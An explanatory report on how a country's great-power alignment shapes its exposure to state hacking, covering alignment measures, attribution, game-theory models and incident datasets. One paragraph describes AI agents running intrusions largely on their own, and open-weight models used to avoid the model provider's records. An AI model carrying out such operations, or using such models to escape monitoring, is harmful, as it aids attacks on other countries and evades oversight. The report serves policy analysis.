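# How a country's alignment with great powers affects its exposure to AI-enabled state hacking

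## What alignment and exposure to state hacking mean

State hacking is computer intrusion that a government carries out, orders or knowingly tolerates against targets in other countries. Governments do it to read one another's secrets, to cause damage, or to prepare to cause damage in a later crisis. A country's alignment with the great powers is one of many reasons governments might target it. If Washington offers an unaligned country a defence agreement, or Beijing offers to build its mobile network, the cabinet wants to know whether accepting would bring more hacking or less. AI makes this harder to answer because it now does part of the work of both hackers and defenders, and because not every country can get the strongest models.

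### Where a country stands

Alignment means how closely a country's treaties, votes, arms, trade and technology tie it to one great power rather than another. A country can have strong ties to more than one power, as Australia does: it has a military alliance with the United States but sells more of its exports to China than to any other country. Researchers have several imperfect ways of combining these ties into a single number.

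A bloc is a great power and the states tied to it by alliance or dependence. Japan belongs to the American bloc. In *The Middle Power Moment*, Patrick (2026) counts Japan among the allies that do not want to endanger their security ties with the United States, even while they look for other partners.

Patrick also finds no agreed definition of a middle power. At Harvard's Belfer Center, O'Sullivan, Mitter and Yusuf use the term in *Middle Powers* only for countries that sit between the United States and China without a full formal commitment to either, and they study thirteen of them. Their definition leaves out Australia and Canada, whose diplomats did much to popularise the label after the Second World War. A wider definition is more useful for judging exposure, because a treaty ally can also move closer to a great power or further away. It covers states with regional influence and some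 freedom of choice, but without the reach of the United States or China. Brazil fits both definitions, with close economic ties to both great powers and an exclusive relationship with neither.

Brazil is also an uncommitted country, meaning it doesn't firmly belong to any bloc. Some countries are uncommitted because they are neutral, which is a legal status. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs traces its duties to the Hague Conventions of 1907. A neutral state must keep out of wars, provide for its own defence, treat the warring sides equally when it exports arms, send them no mercenaries and refuse them its territory. Switzerland still largely adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia after the attack on Ukraine, which its government considers compatible with neutrality, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*. In September 2026 the Swiss voted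 on a stricter form of neutrality that would have ruled out most such sanctions, along with peacetime cooperation with military alliances. Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026) reports that 70.1% voted against it, with a majority against in every canton. Russia may therefore see a legally neutral country as part of the opposing side.

Non-alignment is a policy of staying out of great-power military alliances, and it has no legal status. India helped found the Non-Aligned Movement during the Cold War and still has no mutual defence treaty like NATO's. It now belongs to both BRICS, a group that includes China and Russia, and the Quad, a security partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia.

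A hedging state keeps useful ties with rival great powers so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. In The Asan Forum's *Hedging in Post-Pandemic Asia*, the political scientist Cheng-Chwee Kuik describes hedging as insurance, in which the state refuses to take sides, adopts measures that offset one another, and keeps a fallback. Vietnam is his example of a heavy hedger. It confronts China over the South China Sea and received American aircraft carriers in 2018 and 2020, but China was its largest trading partner when Kuik wrote, and in its 2019 defence white paper it promised not to join any alliance or host foreign bases.

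Kuik (2026) argues in *Theorizing Hedging* that lesser powers usually hedge under uncertainty. He counts formal American allies such as Thailand and Türkiye among the hedgers, so a treaty alone does not determine a country's alignment. Korolev (2025) argues in *When Hedging Fails* that hedging worked for some states and harmed others.

Diplomats who negotiate rules for cyberspace group countries in a similar way, with the liberal democracies in one camp, China and Russia in another, and a "middle ground" that includes Brazil, South Africa, Mexico and India. Buchan and Devanny, in *Cyber Diplomacy in the Middle Ground*, object that this label hides how much those countries differ. The label "uncommitted" has the same problem, since it covers both Switzerland and Vietnam, which differ in most other ways that would matter to a foreign intelligence service.

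### Exposure as a product

Exposure is the chance of being targeted, times the chance that an intrusion succeeds, times the harm it does. A change of alignment can raise one of these factors while lowering another, so its overall effect depends on their product.

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a rival state has a 40% chance of mounting a serious operation against an uncommitted country in a given year. An operation would have a 50% chance of success, and a success would cost the country $100 million. The country then signs a defence agreement with the United States. This makes the rival more interested, and the chance of an operation rises to 60%, but American help with defence cuts the success rate to 30%.

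Before: 0.4 × 0.5 × $100 million = $20 million a year

After: 0.6 × 0.3 × $100 million = $18 million a year

The country attracts 50% more operations but is slightly better off. With targeting at 60%, the agreement reduces exposure only if the success rate falls below one in three. If the promised help cuts the rate only to 40%, exposure rises to $24 million. The harm from a successful operation may also change, because an ally's networks hold other countries' secrets.

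The factors also affect one another. A state that badly wants something will spend more to get it, so the success rate varies by attacker. A sound estimate therefore needs a separate calculation for each likely attacker and each kind of operation. The likely attackers include new allies, since allies spy on each other.

Some middle powers have relatively weak cyber defences. Control Risks, a consultancy that sells advice on cyber risk, reproduces a 2022/23 ranking of cyber defence in twenty large economies in which Saudi Arabia, Mexico, India, Brazil, Turkey and Indonesia took the last six places. Control Risks also expects their growing influence to draw more attention from foreign states. The ranking is several years old and measures general preparedness, so it doesn't provide a success rate to use in the sum.

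### What the hackers are after

The sum differs for each kind of operation. Espionage is intrusion to read or copy information. *Hand and Glove* (2025), from the German research institute SWP, recounts American charges that Russia's security service, the FSB, used a wanted criminal to break into Yahoo in 2014. He obtained login details for at least 500 million email accounts, including those of journalists and government officials. The harm from espionage is slow, and a victim may never notice it.

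Disruptive attacks aim to stop, damage or embarrass their targets, and range from flooding a website with traffic to wiping computers. NotPetya, which SWP attributes to a unit of Russian military intelligence, the GRU, was a severe case. In June 2017 it spread uncontrollably between computers and made their data permanently unreadable. An attack that spreads this way can reach countries that have no part in the dispute.

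Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access to infrastructure now in order to disrupt it in a later crisis. SWP describes China's military Cyberspace Force, created in April 2024, as planning operations that would put other countries' critical infrastructure at risk. Pre-positioning does the victim almost no harm until someone uses the access, so its expected harm is the damage from a future blackout multiplied by the chance that the crisis ever comes.

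In practice, these kinds of hacking overlap. An intruder in a power company's network may want to steal documents or control switches, and the early traces can look the same. Intruders can also change their plans and move from one kind to another. In April 2020 a researcher at a Chinese contractor targeted 81,000 firewalls, the devices that guard an organisation's network, and released ransomware when the victims began to clean up. The US Treasury later judged that the ransomware could have caused oil rigs to malfunction and put lives in danger.

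### Who the operators are

State-backed groups are hackers whom a government employs, directs or knowingly tolerates. SWP counts more than 600 such groups under observation worldwide. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea account for over 70% of the state-backed threats that Europe and its partners have faced since 2000. SWP takes that share from a European database of publicly reported incidents, so it reflects what people in that part of the world noticed and published, and does not show the share for Indonesia or Brazil.

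In Russia, the GRU and the FSB run their own hackers and also use criminals, whom the state shelters as long as they leave Russian targets alone. In China, the Ministry of State Security handles espionage with the help of more than 100 private contractors, while the armed forces keep the riskier operations under direct command. North Korea's hackers steal cryptocurrency to pay for the country's weapons.

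The American bloc also hacks, through bodies such as the US National Security Agency and Britain's GCHQ, but much less of its hacking is publicly documented. The best-documented case from a neutral country came to light only after decades. According to *Operation RUBICON* (2023), a legal study, the CIA and Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, controlled the Swiss firm Crypto AG, which sold rigged cipher machines to governments in over 120 states. Swiss intelligence knew by 1993 at the latest and let the operation run until 2018. The agencies spied through doctored equipment rather than intrusion, and Swiss neutrality was used to help sell the machines. Middle powers also hack. Microsoft tracks state groups from Vietnam, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

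### Names and attribution

Microsoft names hacking groups after weather, with one family of names for each country, such as Typhoon for China, Blizzard for Russia and Sandstorm for Iran. It also has families for the United States (Tornado) and Britain (Fog), but its public list contains no groups in either. As an American company with American government customers, Microsoft would find it hard to publish such a group even if it detected one.

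Other companies have their own naming schemes. Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* gives the example of Midnight Blizzard, which other firms call Cozy Bear, APT29 or UNC2452. The names differ partly as a matter of taste and partly because some are provisional. Mandiant uses UNC numbers for clusters of activity it has not yet attributed to anyone, as Infosecurity Europe explains. The deeper cause is that each company sees hacking activity from its own vantage point, as CrowdStrike (2025) acknowledged when it agreed with Microsoft to match their lists.

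Different companies' names for hacking groups do not match one to one. CrowdStrike's Labyrinth Chollima, a North Korean group, is listed beside four Microsoft names. Anyone who counts groups or campaigns across several companies' reports can easily count one twice or merge two. Just Security's *Call Them What They Are* criticizes the continued lack of a shared, vendor-neutral public standard.

Attribution is a judgement, made with a stated level of confidence, about who carried out an operation. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Herbert Lin distinguishes between identifying the machines, the person who used them, and the party ultimately responsible. The last of these matters most to foreign ministers, and Lin considers it largely a legal and political matter.

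Unit 42, the research arm of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, has published its procedure for naming hacking groups. Its analysts begin with a cluster, usually two or more related events, such as two banks reporting the same malicious file. If they are convinced after at least six months of observation that a single actor is responsible, they give the cluster a temporary group label. A permanent name requires high confidence and strong evidence from several sources about the hackers, their tools, their infrastructure and their victims. Analysts grade each item from A to F for the reliability of the source and from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. They also consider whether someone chose the victims to frame another state. Data from the company's own products gets an A by default. That may be a fair grade for reliability, but it doesn't reflect how little the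 data covers countries where few organisations buy the products.

Analysts usually label their final judgement as high, moderate or low confidence. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, which follows the American intelligence scale, reserves high confidence for sound reasoning based on good evidence from multiple sources, with few gaps and little room for deception. Even a high-confidence judgement can be wrong. Moderate confidence means the account is plausible but not sufficiently corroborated, and low confidence means the information is fragmentary or doubtful.

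Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank, found that only some of the public attributions governments make mention evidence, and just a few include a level of confidence. Many intrusions never lead to a public accusation. A government hedging between two great powers has a particular reason to keep quiet, because accusing either one would damage the goodwill it is trying to keep with both, so the public record probably understates hacking against uncommitted countries.

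### AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps. The model picks an action, such as running a command or opening a file, reads the result, and picks the next, until it finishes or a person stops it. In an AI-assisted operation, people do the intrusion and use AI for parts of it, such as writing code or a convincing email in the target's language. In an agent-run operation, AI agents carry out most of the steps, while people set the targets and steer. AI assistance makes each hacker faster, while agents make the number of countries a state can work on at once depend less on how many skilled hackers it has. This matters a good deal to a country that has so far been too minor to be worth targeting. Victims have trouble telling the two kinds of operation apart because an intruder's traces seldom reveal whether a person or a program typed the commands.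 The company that runs the model can often tell from its own records, but not if the hackers use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the maker's control.

### The analyst's steps

The official's analyst starts by asking which states would want something from this country, and what. The analyst then checks incident data and documented campaigns to see whether states in a similar position have drawn more hacking, and whether attacks tend to follow a diplomatic move. The next step is to estimate how far AI reduces the resources an operation takes and brings smaller targets within reach. The analyst also needs to find out what defensive access each alignment would bring, meaning permission to use the strongest restricted AI models to find and fix the country's own weaknesses. The analyst then does the sum with these estimates for a move towards Washington, a move towards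 Beijing and staying put.

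## Who would want to hack the country, and why

The analyst first lists the governments that might hack the country and each one's reason for doing so. From the reason, the analyst can infer what a government would target, such as a trade ministry's email or a port's control systems, and whether a change of alignment would make an attack more or less likely.

A state needs capability as well as motive to rank near the top of the list. Some states hack year after year and others only occasionally, a difference the political scientist William Akoto attributes to fixed costs. American University's *William Akoto, Cyber Conflict as Statecraft* (2026) summarises his theory that sustained hacking starts only after a state has paid those costs and built up a high level of skill and organisation. A hostile neighbour without that capability therefore ranks below a great power with only a mild interest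 in the country.

### Reasons to attack

Great powers have reason to spy on a government that hasn't chosen a side because they don't know what it will do. Washington and Beijing would both like to know whether it will let foreign warships into its ports, and what the other has offered it. This reason is strongest while the country is negotiating and weakens once it commits to a side, though allies can change position too. *Cyber Espionage Among Allies* (2025), by the security company CYFIRMA, reports that the United States stepped up surveillance of its own allies during the tariff disputes of 2024 and 2025, partly to detect moves towards China. CYFIRMA's older cases come from leaked documents, but for this one it relies on unattributed reports.

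Some attacks punish a country for a decision and warn others against making the same one. According to SC Media's *NATO members increasingly targeted by state-sponsored cyberattacks*, analysts at Google's security firm Mandiant concluded that Russian groups were stealing from and disrupting NATO countries partly to discourage them from backing Ukraine. *Russia Continuing Cyberthreats Against NATO Countries* (Dyner, 2023) reports Microsoft's figures for the most frequent Russian targets outside Ukraine: the United States with 21% of the activity, Poland with 10% and Britain with 9%. Poland's high ranking could reflect punishment, but it could also reflect ordinary espionage on a neighbour of the war zone, and Microsoft mainly sees its own customers' networks. Punishment follows decisions more than formal status, so a neutral country that adopts sanctions gives the same offence as an ally that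 does.

A state that expects a war with a great power also has reason to prepare cyberattacks on that power's allies. The Cipher Brief's *Equipping U.S. Partners in Cyberspace is a Must* lists power grids, water systems, railways, ports and airfields as things American forces might need in a partner country during a war. Disabling them could slow those forces down, so they are natural targets for hackers seeking access before a war starts. This motive is strongest against a treaty ally that hosts foreign troops. It also applies to an uncommitted country if a rival's planners expect American ships to use its harbours, whatever the country intends.

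Attackers may also want to reach a stronger state through a weaker partner. The Heritage Foundation's *The case for spying on friends* notes that an unfriendly government can steal shared intelligence from the friendly country that received it. Shared suppliers create another route. FP Analytics (2025), in a brief that carries Microsoft's name, counts 727 recorded attacks on critical infrastructure in NATO countries between 2020 and 2024. Of these, 44 hit digital service providers, and at least three of those attacks affected infrastructure in more than one country. That last number is small, but it would not include an attacker who quietly used one country's network to read another's secrets. A new ally with weak defences and access to good intelligence is the most attractive target of this kind.

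Commercial gain is the motive for hacking that depends least on alignment. *Who spies on whom* (Akoto, 2024) found that two countries are less likely to attempt economic espionage against each other the more their products differ in complexity. A thief needs factories that can use the stolen plans, so a country that makes advanced machinery has most to fear from other countries that make it, including its friends. Akoto adds that such espionage seems confined to a few advanced economies. But *State-sponsored economic cyber espionage for commercial purposes on the rise*, published in The Strategist, reports that emerging economies in Asia, the Middle East and North Africa appear increasingly affected and that their governments have yet to acknowledge it. If so, the data partly reflect which governments disclose espionage.

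Alignment affects who would want to hack a country mainly through trade. In *Blocking Exports and Raising Tariffs is a Bad Defense Against Cyber Espionage* (2025), Akoto argues that American efforts to cut trade ties with China may drive more state hacking. A middle power that joins American export controls might give Chinese firms the same reason to want it hacked, since they could no longer buy the restricted goods from it.

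### Why friends spy on each other but rarely disrupt each other

Friendly governments have interests that only partly overlap. A commentary in War on the Rocks notes that limited trust leads them both to withhold classified information from one another and to spy on one another. According to CYFIRMA, files leaked in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency had intercepted German Chancellor Angela Merkel's communications. Files from 2015 showed the agency monitoring Japan's cabinet office, central bank and trade ministry around the time of major trade negotiations. French intelligence collected the confidential bids of American companies competing with French ones to sell fighter jets to India.

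Spying on friendly countries covers different subjects from spying on enemies. Dictus's *Spying on Friends and Foes* analysed American presidents' daily intelligence briefs from 1961 to 1973. The entries on friendly countries dealt more with politics and economics, and less with military affairs, than those on enemies.

What keeps this spying within bounds is the fear of losing a useful friend. A game-theory model by bin Oslan and Johnson (2024), in *Spies in a Barrel*, shows how the restraint could work. Each of two states has a leader and an intelligence officer. In every round each officer chooses how much to spy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the same number is the chance that the other side notices. A leader who notices can expose the spying, which ends it for both states, or ignore it and keep the benefit of good relations, α. Everyone counts a gain in the next round as worth only a fraction,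 δ, of a gain now. The most spying that a leader will ignore is

x* = α(1 − δ) / (δ(1 − α))

Suppose good relations are worth 0.4 and δ is 0.6. The leader ignores spying up to 0.44. An officer who stays at that level collects 0.44 each round, worth 1.11 after discounting. An officer who takes everything at once gets 1 and loses the network, so restraint is the better choice. If good relations are worth only 0.3, the leader's limit falls to 0.29 and restraint is worth only 0.71, so both officers take everything at once. In this model, friends tolerate more spying than rivals do, and when a friendship cools, spying can become more aggressive as well as less tolerated.

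bin Oslan and Johnson then add a cost for a leader whose spies come to public notice abroad. With a cost of 0.1 in the first example, the limit drops from 0.44 to 0.35 and restraint no longer pays. They model espionage only, but this helps explain why disruption between friends is so rare. A leader can ignore a stolen cable. A leader can't ignore a blackout that millions of voters have sat through. Disruption also gains a friend very little, because it damages an economy with which the attacker trades and a partner it may need in a war. CYFIRMA knew of no confirmed destructive cyberattack by an ally, even amid the tariff disputes.

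The consequences of being caught spying vary widely. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, cancelled a state visit to Washington after learning that the Americans had hacked her communications and the state oil company. When the United States caught an Israeli agent inside its naval intelligence in the 1980s, wider relations hardly suffered, as Ian Bond of the Centre for European Reform recalled in the Carnegie Endowment's *Judy Asks* (2014). Rivals can also impose sanctions, which Akoto (2021), in *International trade and cyber conflict*, weighs against the value of stolen trade secrets. The risk of such consequences probably restrains states least when they target hedging countries, which have reason to keep quiet about intrusions.

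### Whether an ally would strike back

An ally can deter attackers by threatening to retaliate. Eisenmann (2025) argues that democracies need to keep credible options for conventional military retaliation. NATO has declared that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, its promise of collective defence. Voters partly determine whether an elected government would act on such a promise.

*Public opinion and alliance commitments in cybersecurity* (Gomez and Winger, 2024) reports a December 2022 experiment in which 1,424 Americans each read about an imaginary destructive cyberattack on an American ally. The researchers created eight versions by randomly varying whether the text mentioned the two countries' mutual defence treaty, whether more than a hundred people died, and whether Russia had attacked Britain or China had attacked Japan. Participants then rated their support for a retaliatory cyberattack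 and for a conventional military strike on a six-point scale. The questions included a warning that the aggressor might hit back at the United States.

Average support was lukewarm, at 3.37 for a cyberattack and 3.26 for a military strike. Mentioning the treaty raised support for a cyberattack but had no significant effect on support for a military strike. Support for a cyberattack was also higher after the Russian attack on Britain than after the Chinese attack on Japan, again with no significant difference in support for a military strike. The deaths made no measurable difference overall. Mentioning the treaty had a larger effect on support for a cyberattack among people who knew more about cybersecurity. Each one-point rise in their knowledge score added 0.79 points to the effect (confidence interval 0.19 to 1.40). The average knowledge score was only 0.29, so this finding concerns a well-informed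 minority, which probably includes the officials who make these decisions.

The comparison with Japan is discouraging for an Asian middle power, but the experiment can't explain the difference. Gomez and Winger changed the attacker and the victim together, so Americans may have cared more about Britain, or been readier to confront Russia. Both victims were close treaty allies, and a country that Washington is courting today may get a looser arrangement. *Allies and partners* (Gomez, Winger and Sukin, 2025) describes how the United States now supplements its Cold War alliances with less formal partnerships. Gomez and Winger expected less public support for countries without an explicit commitment, but their experiment didn't test this. A more recent article in War on the Rocks adds that Washington has become a less predictable partner under President Trump, which makes any such promise less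 valuable to the country and less likely to deter its attackers.

### Whether an ally would help with defence

An ally can also make attacks fail by training people and sharing what it knows. Kostyuk (2024), in *Allies and diffusion of state military cybercapacity*, argues that military cyber forces spread through this kind of help, and that threats alone don't explain which countries start building them. States that already have such forces help allies that don't, because one ally's weak networks endanger the others. The weaker state accepts because building alone would be harder, and sometimes because it fears that its allies will otherwise abandon it in a conventional war. Kostyuk found support for this in data on the first steps countries took toward building these forces between 2000 and 2018.

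A related study, Kostyuk and Sidorova's *Role of International Organizations and Formal Alliances in the Global Diffusion* (2024), examined when 160 countries adopted their first national cybersecurity strategy, which 97 had done by the end of 2018. A one-standard-deviation increase in strategy adoption by a country's allies was associated with a 25% higher rate of adoption (hazard ratio 1.25). The number of large known cyberattacks a country had suffered had no detectable effect (1.03, with a range from 0.93 to 1.15), and neither did a common language. The share of people online had a much stronger association than alliances, with a ratio of about 2.2.

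Publishing a strategy doesn't keep intruders out. The study also only partly adjusts for similarities among allies, and it counts only major past attacks that became public. Kirisci and Haskologlu (2025) propose a different explanation, that the professionalism of a country's armed forces can determine whether it develops military cyber capacity. If they are right, an ally's help would do little for a country whose forces couldn't use it.

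### How a bloc changes the attacker's choice

An attacker may belong to an alliance too. *The Cyber Alliance Game* (Benkő and Biczók, 2024) models two states from opposing alliances, either of which may find the same unknown software flaw. A state that finds it can use it to attack on its own or share it with its alliance, which then decides what to do. If an attack succeeds, the attacker gains 1 and the victim loses 1. The alliance gives a state a reward, R, for sharing. The first state's skill, p, is its chance of finding the flaw, and the second state's chance is 1 − p. When both attack, q measures how quick the first state is to strike.

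In Benkő and Biczók's worked example, the first state is more skilled (p = 0.6) but less aggressive (q = 0.3), and the rewards for sharing are 0.7 and 0.45. Each cell lists the first state's expected payoff, then the second's.

| | Second state shares | Second state attacks |
|---|---|---|
| First state shares | 0.42, 0.18 | 0.428, 0.16 |
| First state attacks | 0.36, −0.072 | 0.008, −0.008 |

The first state does better by sharing than by attacking, whatever the second does. The second, expecting this, gets 0.18 from sharing and 0.16 from attacking, so it shares too. Both states sharing is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing its choice alone. Under the formulas behind the table, when the other side shares, a state prefers to share only if its reward is larger than its own chance of finding the flaw. The more skilled state therefore needs the larger reward. The second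 state would attack if its reward fell from 0.45 to 0.3.

Benkő and Biczók then multiply the reward by a factor that depends on how much say the member has in its alliance. The factor is 1.5 for a member that decides everything, 0.45 for one of four members that each hold a veto, and 0.1 for a member with no say. A member that decides everything nearly always shares, while a member with no say nearly always attacks on its own. Defensive alliances can discourage solo attacks by penalising them.

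This suggests that analysts should consider the subordinate members of a rival bloc separately from its leader. The game can't show which alignment is safest, because it has no uncommitted states, every attack succeeds and nobody retaliates. Benkő and Biczók also leave out what the alliance does with a shared flaw, which might be to launch a larger joint attack. They chose the factors to illustrate the idea and didn't measure any real alliance.

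### Three predictions

Ukraine's defence against Russian hacking shows the value of foreign help more than that of bloc membership. Kenneth Geers, in a report for the Atlantic Council, compares Ukraine's defence soon after its 2014 revolution, when it worked largely alone, with its defence of the 2019 presidential election alongside foreign partners. The second went better, and Geers concludes that only political and military alliances are likely to produce results. But Ukraine wasn't a NATO member in 2019, and it still had no alliance treaty when it received extensive help from Western governments and technology companies after the 2022 invasion, which the Carnegie Endowment (2022) describes.

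The opposite view is that joining a bloc attracts attacks, because it gives the rival reasons to punish the country and prepare for war against it. *Cyber Conundrum (2026)* cites Microsoft's finding that Russian cyberattacks on NATO countries rose by 25% in 2025. No country joined NATO that year, so the rise shows how Russia treated existing members but not whether joining attracts attacks. Leppo's dissertation on defence pacts since the Second World War found that deeper alliances were associated with more conflict. Leppo suggests that deep alliances may embolden their members, or that states may form them because they already expect conflict. If the second explanation is right, an uncommitted country can't avoid the danger by staying out of an alliance.

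A third possibility is that staying uncommitted draws spies from both sides. Each great power wants to know which way the country will go, and neither would damage an alliance by spying to find out.

Joining a bloc might increase the rival's hacking attempts, reduce the share that succeed and lead the new ally to spy less, all at the same time. Comparing total incidents before and after a treaty therefore can't separate these effects. Analysts need separate counts of attempts and successes, and a comparison with similar countries that stayed out. If joining protects a country, the share of attempts that succeed should fall. If joining attracts attacks, the rival's attempts should rise after the decision becomes known. A rise that began earlier would suggest that the danger drove the country into the alliance. If being uncommitted draws spies from both sides, rival great powers should be found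 intruding on the same ministries, and intrusions by the chosen power should decline once the country commits.

All of these comparisons are harder to make because new allies bring security teams and companies that find intrusions nobody had noticed, so the recorded number can rise while the real number falls. Researchers can remove part of this error by dating each intrusion from when it began, where the evidence allows. The prediction about spies from both sides is the hardest to check, because the public record contains so little American hacking.

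### Leaving friends off the list

Friendly states as well as rivals may want to hack a country, though lists of likely hackers often include only the rival bloc. The Los Angeles Times' *When Allies Steal Secrets* reported, citing the US National Counterintelligence Center, that more than 90 countries had an intelligence presence in the United States. The chief offenders were China, Japan, Israel, France, South Korea, Taiwan and India, all then on fairly good terms with Washington.

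In June 2026 the Pentagon rated Israel, one of America's closest partners, a "critical" counterintelligence threat, according to The News International's *US identifies Israel as 'critical' counterintelligence threat amid rising espionage fears* (2026), citing an NBC report. Israel's embassy called the claims baseless. Barda (2026) notes in *The espionage affair*, an opinion piece in an Israeli outlet, that the leaked document reportedly cites concerns rather than forensic evidence.

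Allies of the United States now have similar doubts about Washington. *Cómo las potencias medianas están replanteándose el espionaje* (2026), an Economist article carried by Infobae, describes middle powers rethinking espionage in response to threats from Russia and China, and perhaps also from the United States. Neighbours in the same alliance can also be rivals, as Greece and Turkey are in NATO. By 2022, more than half of NATO's members had or were acquiring the means to carry out cyberattacks, according to *Five good reasons for NATO's pragmatic approach to offensive cyberspace operations* (2022).

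A country that signs a defence agreement with Washington should therefore still count the United States among the states that might hack it, but for a different reason. American interest in the country's power grid, if there was any, should fall, while interest in its trade position and its dealings with Beijing will probably continue.

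## What incident data say about alignment and targeting

To test any of the three predictions, researchers need to know how closely each country is aligned with each great power and how often states hack it. They measure alignment in several ways, which can give quite different results for the same country. Hacking is harder to measure because researchers can count only the intrusions that somebody has made public.

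### Measures of alignment

Much of the statistical work relies on votes in the UN General Assembly, where nearly every state votes yes or no, or abstains, on dozens of resolutions a year. The simplest score is the share of votes on which two countries agree, counting a vote as half an agreement when one abstains and the other takes a side. Here are five votes by an invented country.

| Resolution | The country | United States | China |
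|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | Abstain | No | Yes |
| D | No | No | Abstain |
| E | Yes | Abstain | Yes |

Agreement with the United States: (0 + 1 + ½ + 1 + ½) ÷ 5 = 60%

Agreement with China: (1 + 1 + ½ + ½ + 1) ÷ 5 = 80%

A variant called the S-score doubles the share and subtracts one, so it ranges from −1 for complete opposition to 1 for complete agreement. On this scale, the country scores 0.2 with the United States and 0.6 with China.

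Both versions depend heavily on which resolutions the Assembly votes on. Suppose next year it repeats these five votes and adds five resolutions on the Palestinian territories, on which the country and China vote yes and the United States votes no. The country's agreement with the United States drops to 30% and its agreement with China rises to 90%, although its positions have not changed.

Michael Bailey and colleagues built ideal-point scores to deal with this problem. Their model gives each country a position θ on a single line for each year. It assigns each resolution two cut-offs and a number β, which measures how sharply the resolution divides the two ends of the line.

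leaning = β × θ + chance

A country votes no if its leaning is below the lower cut-off, yes if it is above the upper one, and abstains in between. A resolution that Washington dislikes might have a β of −1 and cut-offs at −1 and 0. If the United States has a score of 2, its leaning is around −2 and it has about a 2% chance of voting yes. A country with a score of −0.5 has about a 69% chance. The Assembly votes on some nearly identical texts year after year, and the model keeps β and the cut-offs fixed for those texts, so a country's score moves mainly when it changes its vote on the same question. The distance between two countries' scores measures how far apart they stand.

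Few General Assembly resolutions are binding, though, and a vote on nuclear disarmament reveals little about whose warships a government would let into its ports. A defence treaty is a stronger commitment, but treaties change so rarely that an ally can drift away for years without its alignment score changing. A country's arms suppliers reveal a dependence that is hard to fake, since a foreign-built air force needs foreign spare parts for decades, but they also partly reflect the choices of an earlier generation. Technology suppliers matter most directly for hacking, because whoever builds a mobile network may be able to get into it, but consistent yearly records of them are harder to find.

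India comes out differently on each of the four.

| Measure | Where it puts India |
|---|---|
| General Assembly votes | Closer to China and Russia than to the United States |
| Defence treaties | With no great power |
| Arms suppliers | Close to Russia, its main supplier for decades, though France and the United States have gained ground |
| Technology suppliers | Away from China: India left Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G trials in 2021 |

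The voting measure places India close to China, even though Indian and Chinese soldiers killed one another on their border in 2020. An analyst using only one of these measures could reach almost any conclusion about whether India's alignment protects it, depending on which one they chose.

Researchers often choose a measure of alignment for practical reasons. Yoo and Lee (2026), in *An Unexpected Link between Export Sanctions and Cyberespionage*, chose UN votes over alliance data and four other indices because those covered too few years.

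### What counts as an incident

Many of the statistical studies use the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset (DCID), which covers incidents between pairs of countries, or dyads. Version 2.0, which its makers described in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, contains 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020. Of these, 61% are espionage, 28% are simple disruption and 10.7% are more serious attacks that damage the target's systems. Each incident is a whole operation by one state against another, whether a one-day website attack or a campaign that lasted years. No incident scores above six on the dataset's ten-point severity scale, where ten means mass deaths.

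The dataset covers only pairs of states that are active rivals, to keep the work manageable, and excludes criminals and other non-state hackers. Each incident must have a news article and, since version 2.0, a technical report, so intrusions that nobody wrote about are missing.

Shostack + Friends Blog's *The Fog of Reporting on Cyberwar* quotes the original team's early findings, in which only 20 of 124 rival pairs had any cyber conflict between 2001 and 2011, with 95 attacks in total. Between versions 1.5 and 2.0 of the dataset, total incidents rose 63%, from 266 to 433, but incidents against Britain rose 333%, against Turkey 175% and against Vietnam 100%. The new version covers a longer period and the team rebuilt the data, so these increases partly reflect how thoroughly people searched.

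A dataset that covers only pairs of rival states includes an uncommitted country, such as Vietnam, only if it has a rival. Researchers can use it to see how often, and for what purpose, Vietnam's rivals have hacked it, but it leaves out spying by other governments. It also leaves out countries with no active rival, even if many foreign intelligence services have penetrated their ministries. Researchers therefore can't use it to determine whether staying uncommitted is safer than joining a bloc.

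The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) records attacks worldwide that matter for foreign and security policy. SWP's *European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC)* describes it as a consortium of SWP, the universities of Heidelberg and Innsbruck, and the Cyber Policy Institute. Version 1.3 of EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* has 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024, each with up to 60 pieces of information that specialists in politics, law and technology have reviewed. Because it also covers attacks between countries that aren't rivals and attacks by groups without state backing, it is the better source on uncommitted countries, provided somebody reported the attacks on them.

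Broader definitions give much larger numbers. By February 2026, *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0* contained 16,382 events from 2014 onwards. It draws on news in several languages, which should improve its coverage of countries that the English-language press neglects. EuRepoC's *Quantifying Cyber Conflict* notes that estimates of the yearly number of incidents range from thousands to billions. Any figure for how often a country is attacked therefore means little unless the reader knows what was counted as an attack.

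### Similar factories and export bans

Akoto finds that countries with similar products spy on each other more. He tested this against an older theory that a country steals from those it depends on, so a country that has to import jet engines hacks the company that makes them. Akoto grants that dependence matters too, but similarity was the stronger predictor in his global sample of country pairs. In one of his examples, from 2012, hackers stole trade secrets from SolarWorld, an American maker of solar panels. China was building up its own solar industry, and Chinese companies then developed competing products from the stolen designs.

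Industrial similarity is correlated with alignment because many of the countries with the most advanced factories are American allies. South Korea makes advanced electronics and would attract spies even without its alliance with the United States.

Yoo and Lee tested the same idea as part of a larger study of export sanctions. Their main analysis has 711,044 observations, each covering one country's actions toward another in one year between 2001 and 2020. They first predicted which countries would be under another's export sanctions, using past sanctions, trade dependence and agreement in UN votes. They then estimated the number of espionage incidents in DCID, controlling for the part of the sanctions they had failed to predict, in case some hidden cause was driving both sanctions and spying.

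Yoo and Lee found that a country under export sanctions carried out about 153% more espionage against the country imposing them. The standard error implies a range of roughly 19% to 435%. Using EuRepoC's incidents up to 2024 instead of DCID's, they found an increase of about 96%. These estimates are especially useful to a middle power deciding whether to join American controls on exports to China. If China had been behind one recorded incident in that country every five years, the main estimate would imply about one every two years after it joined.

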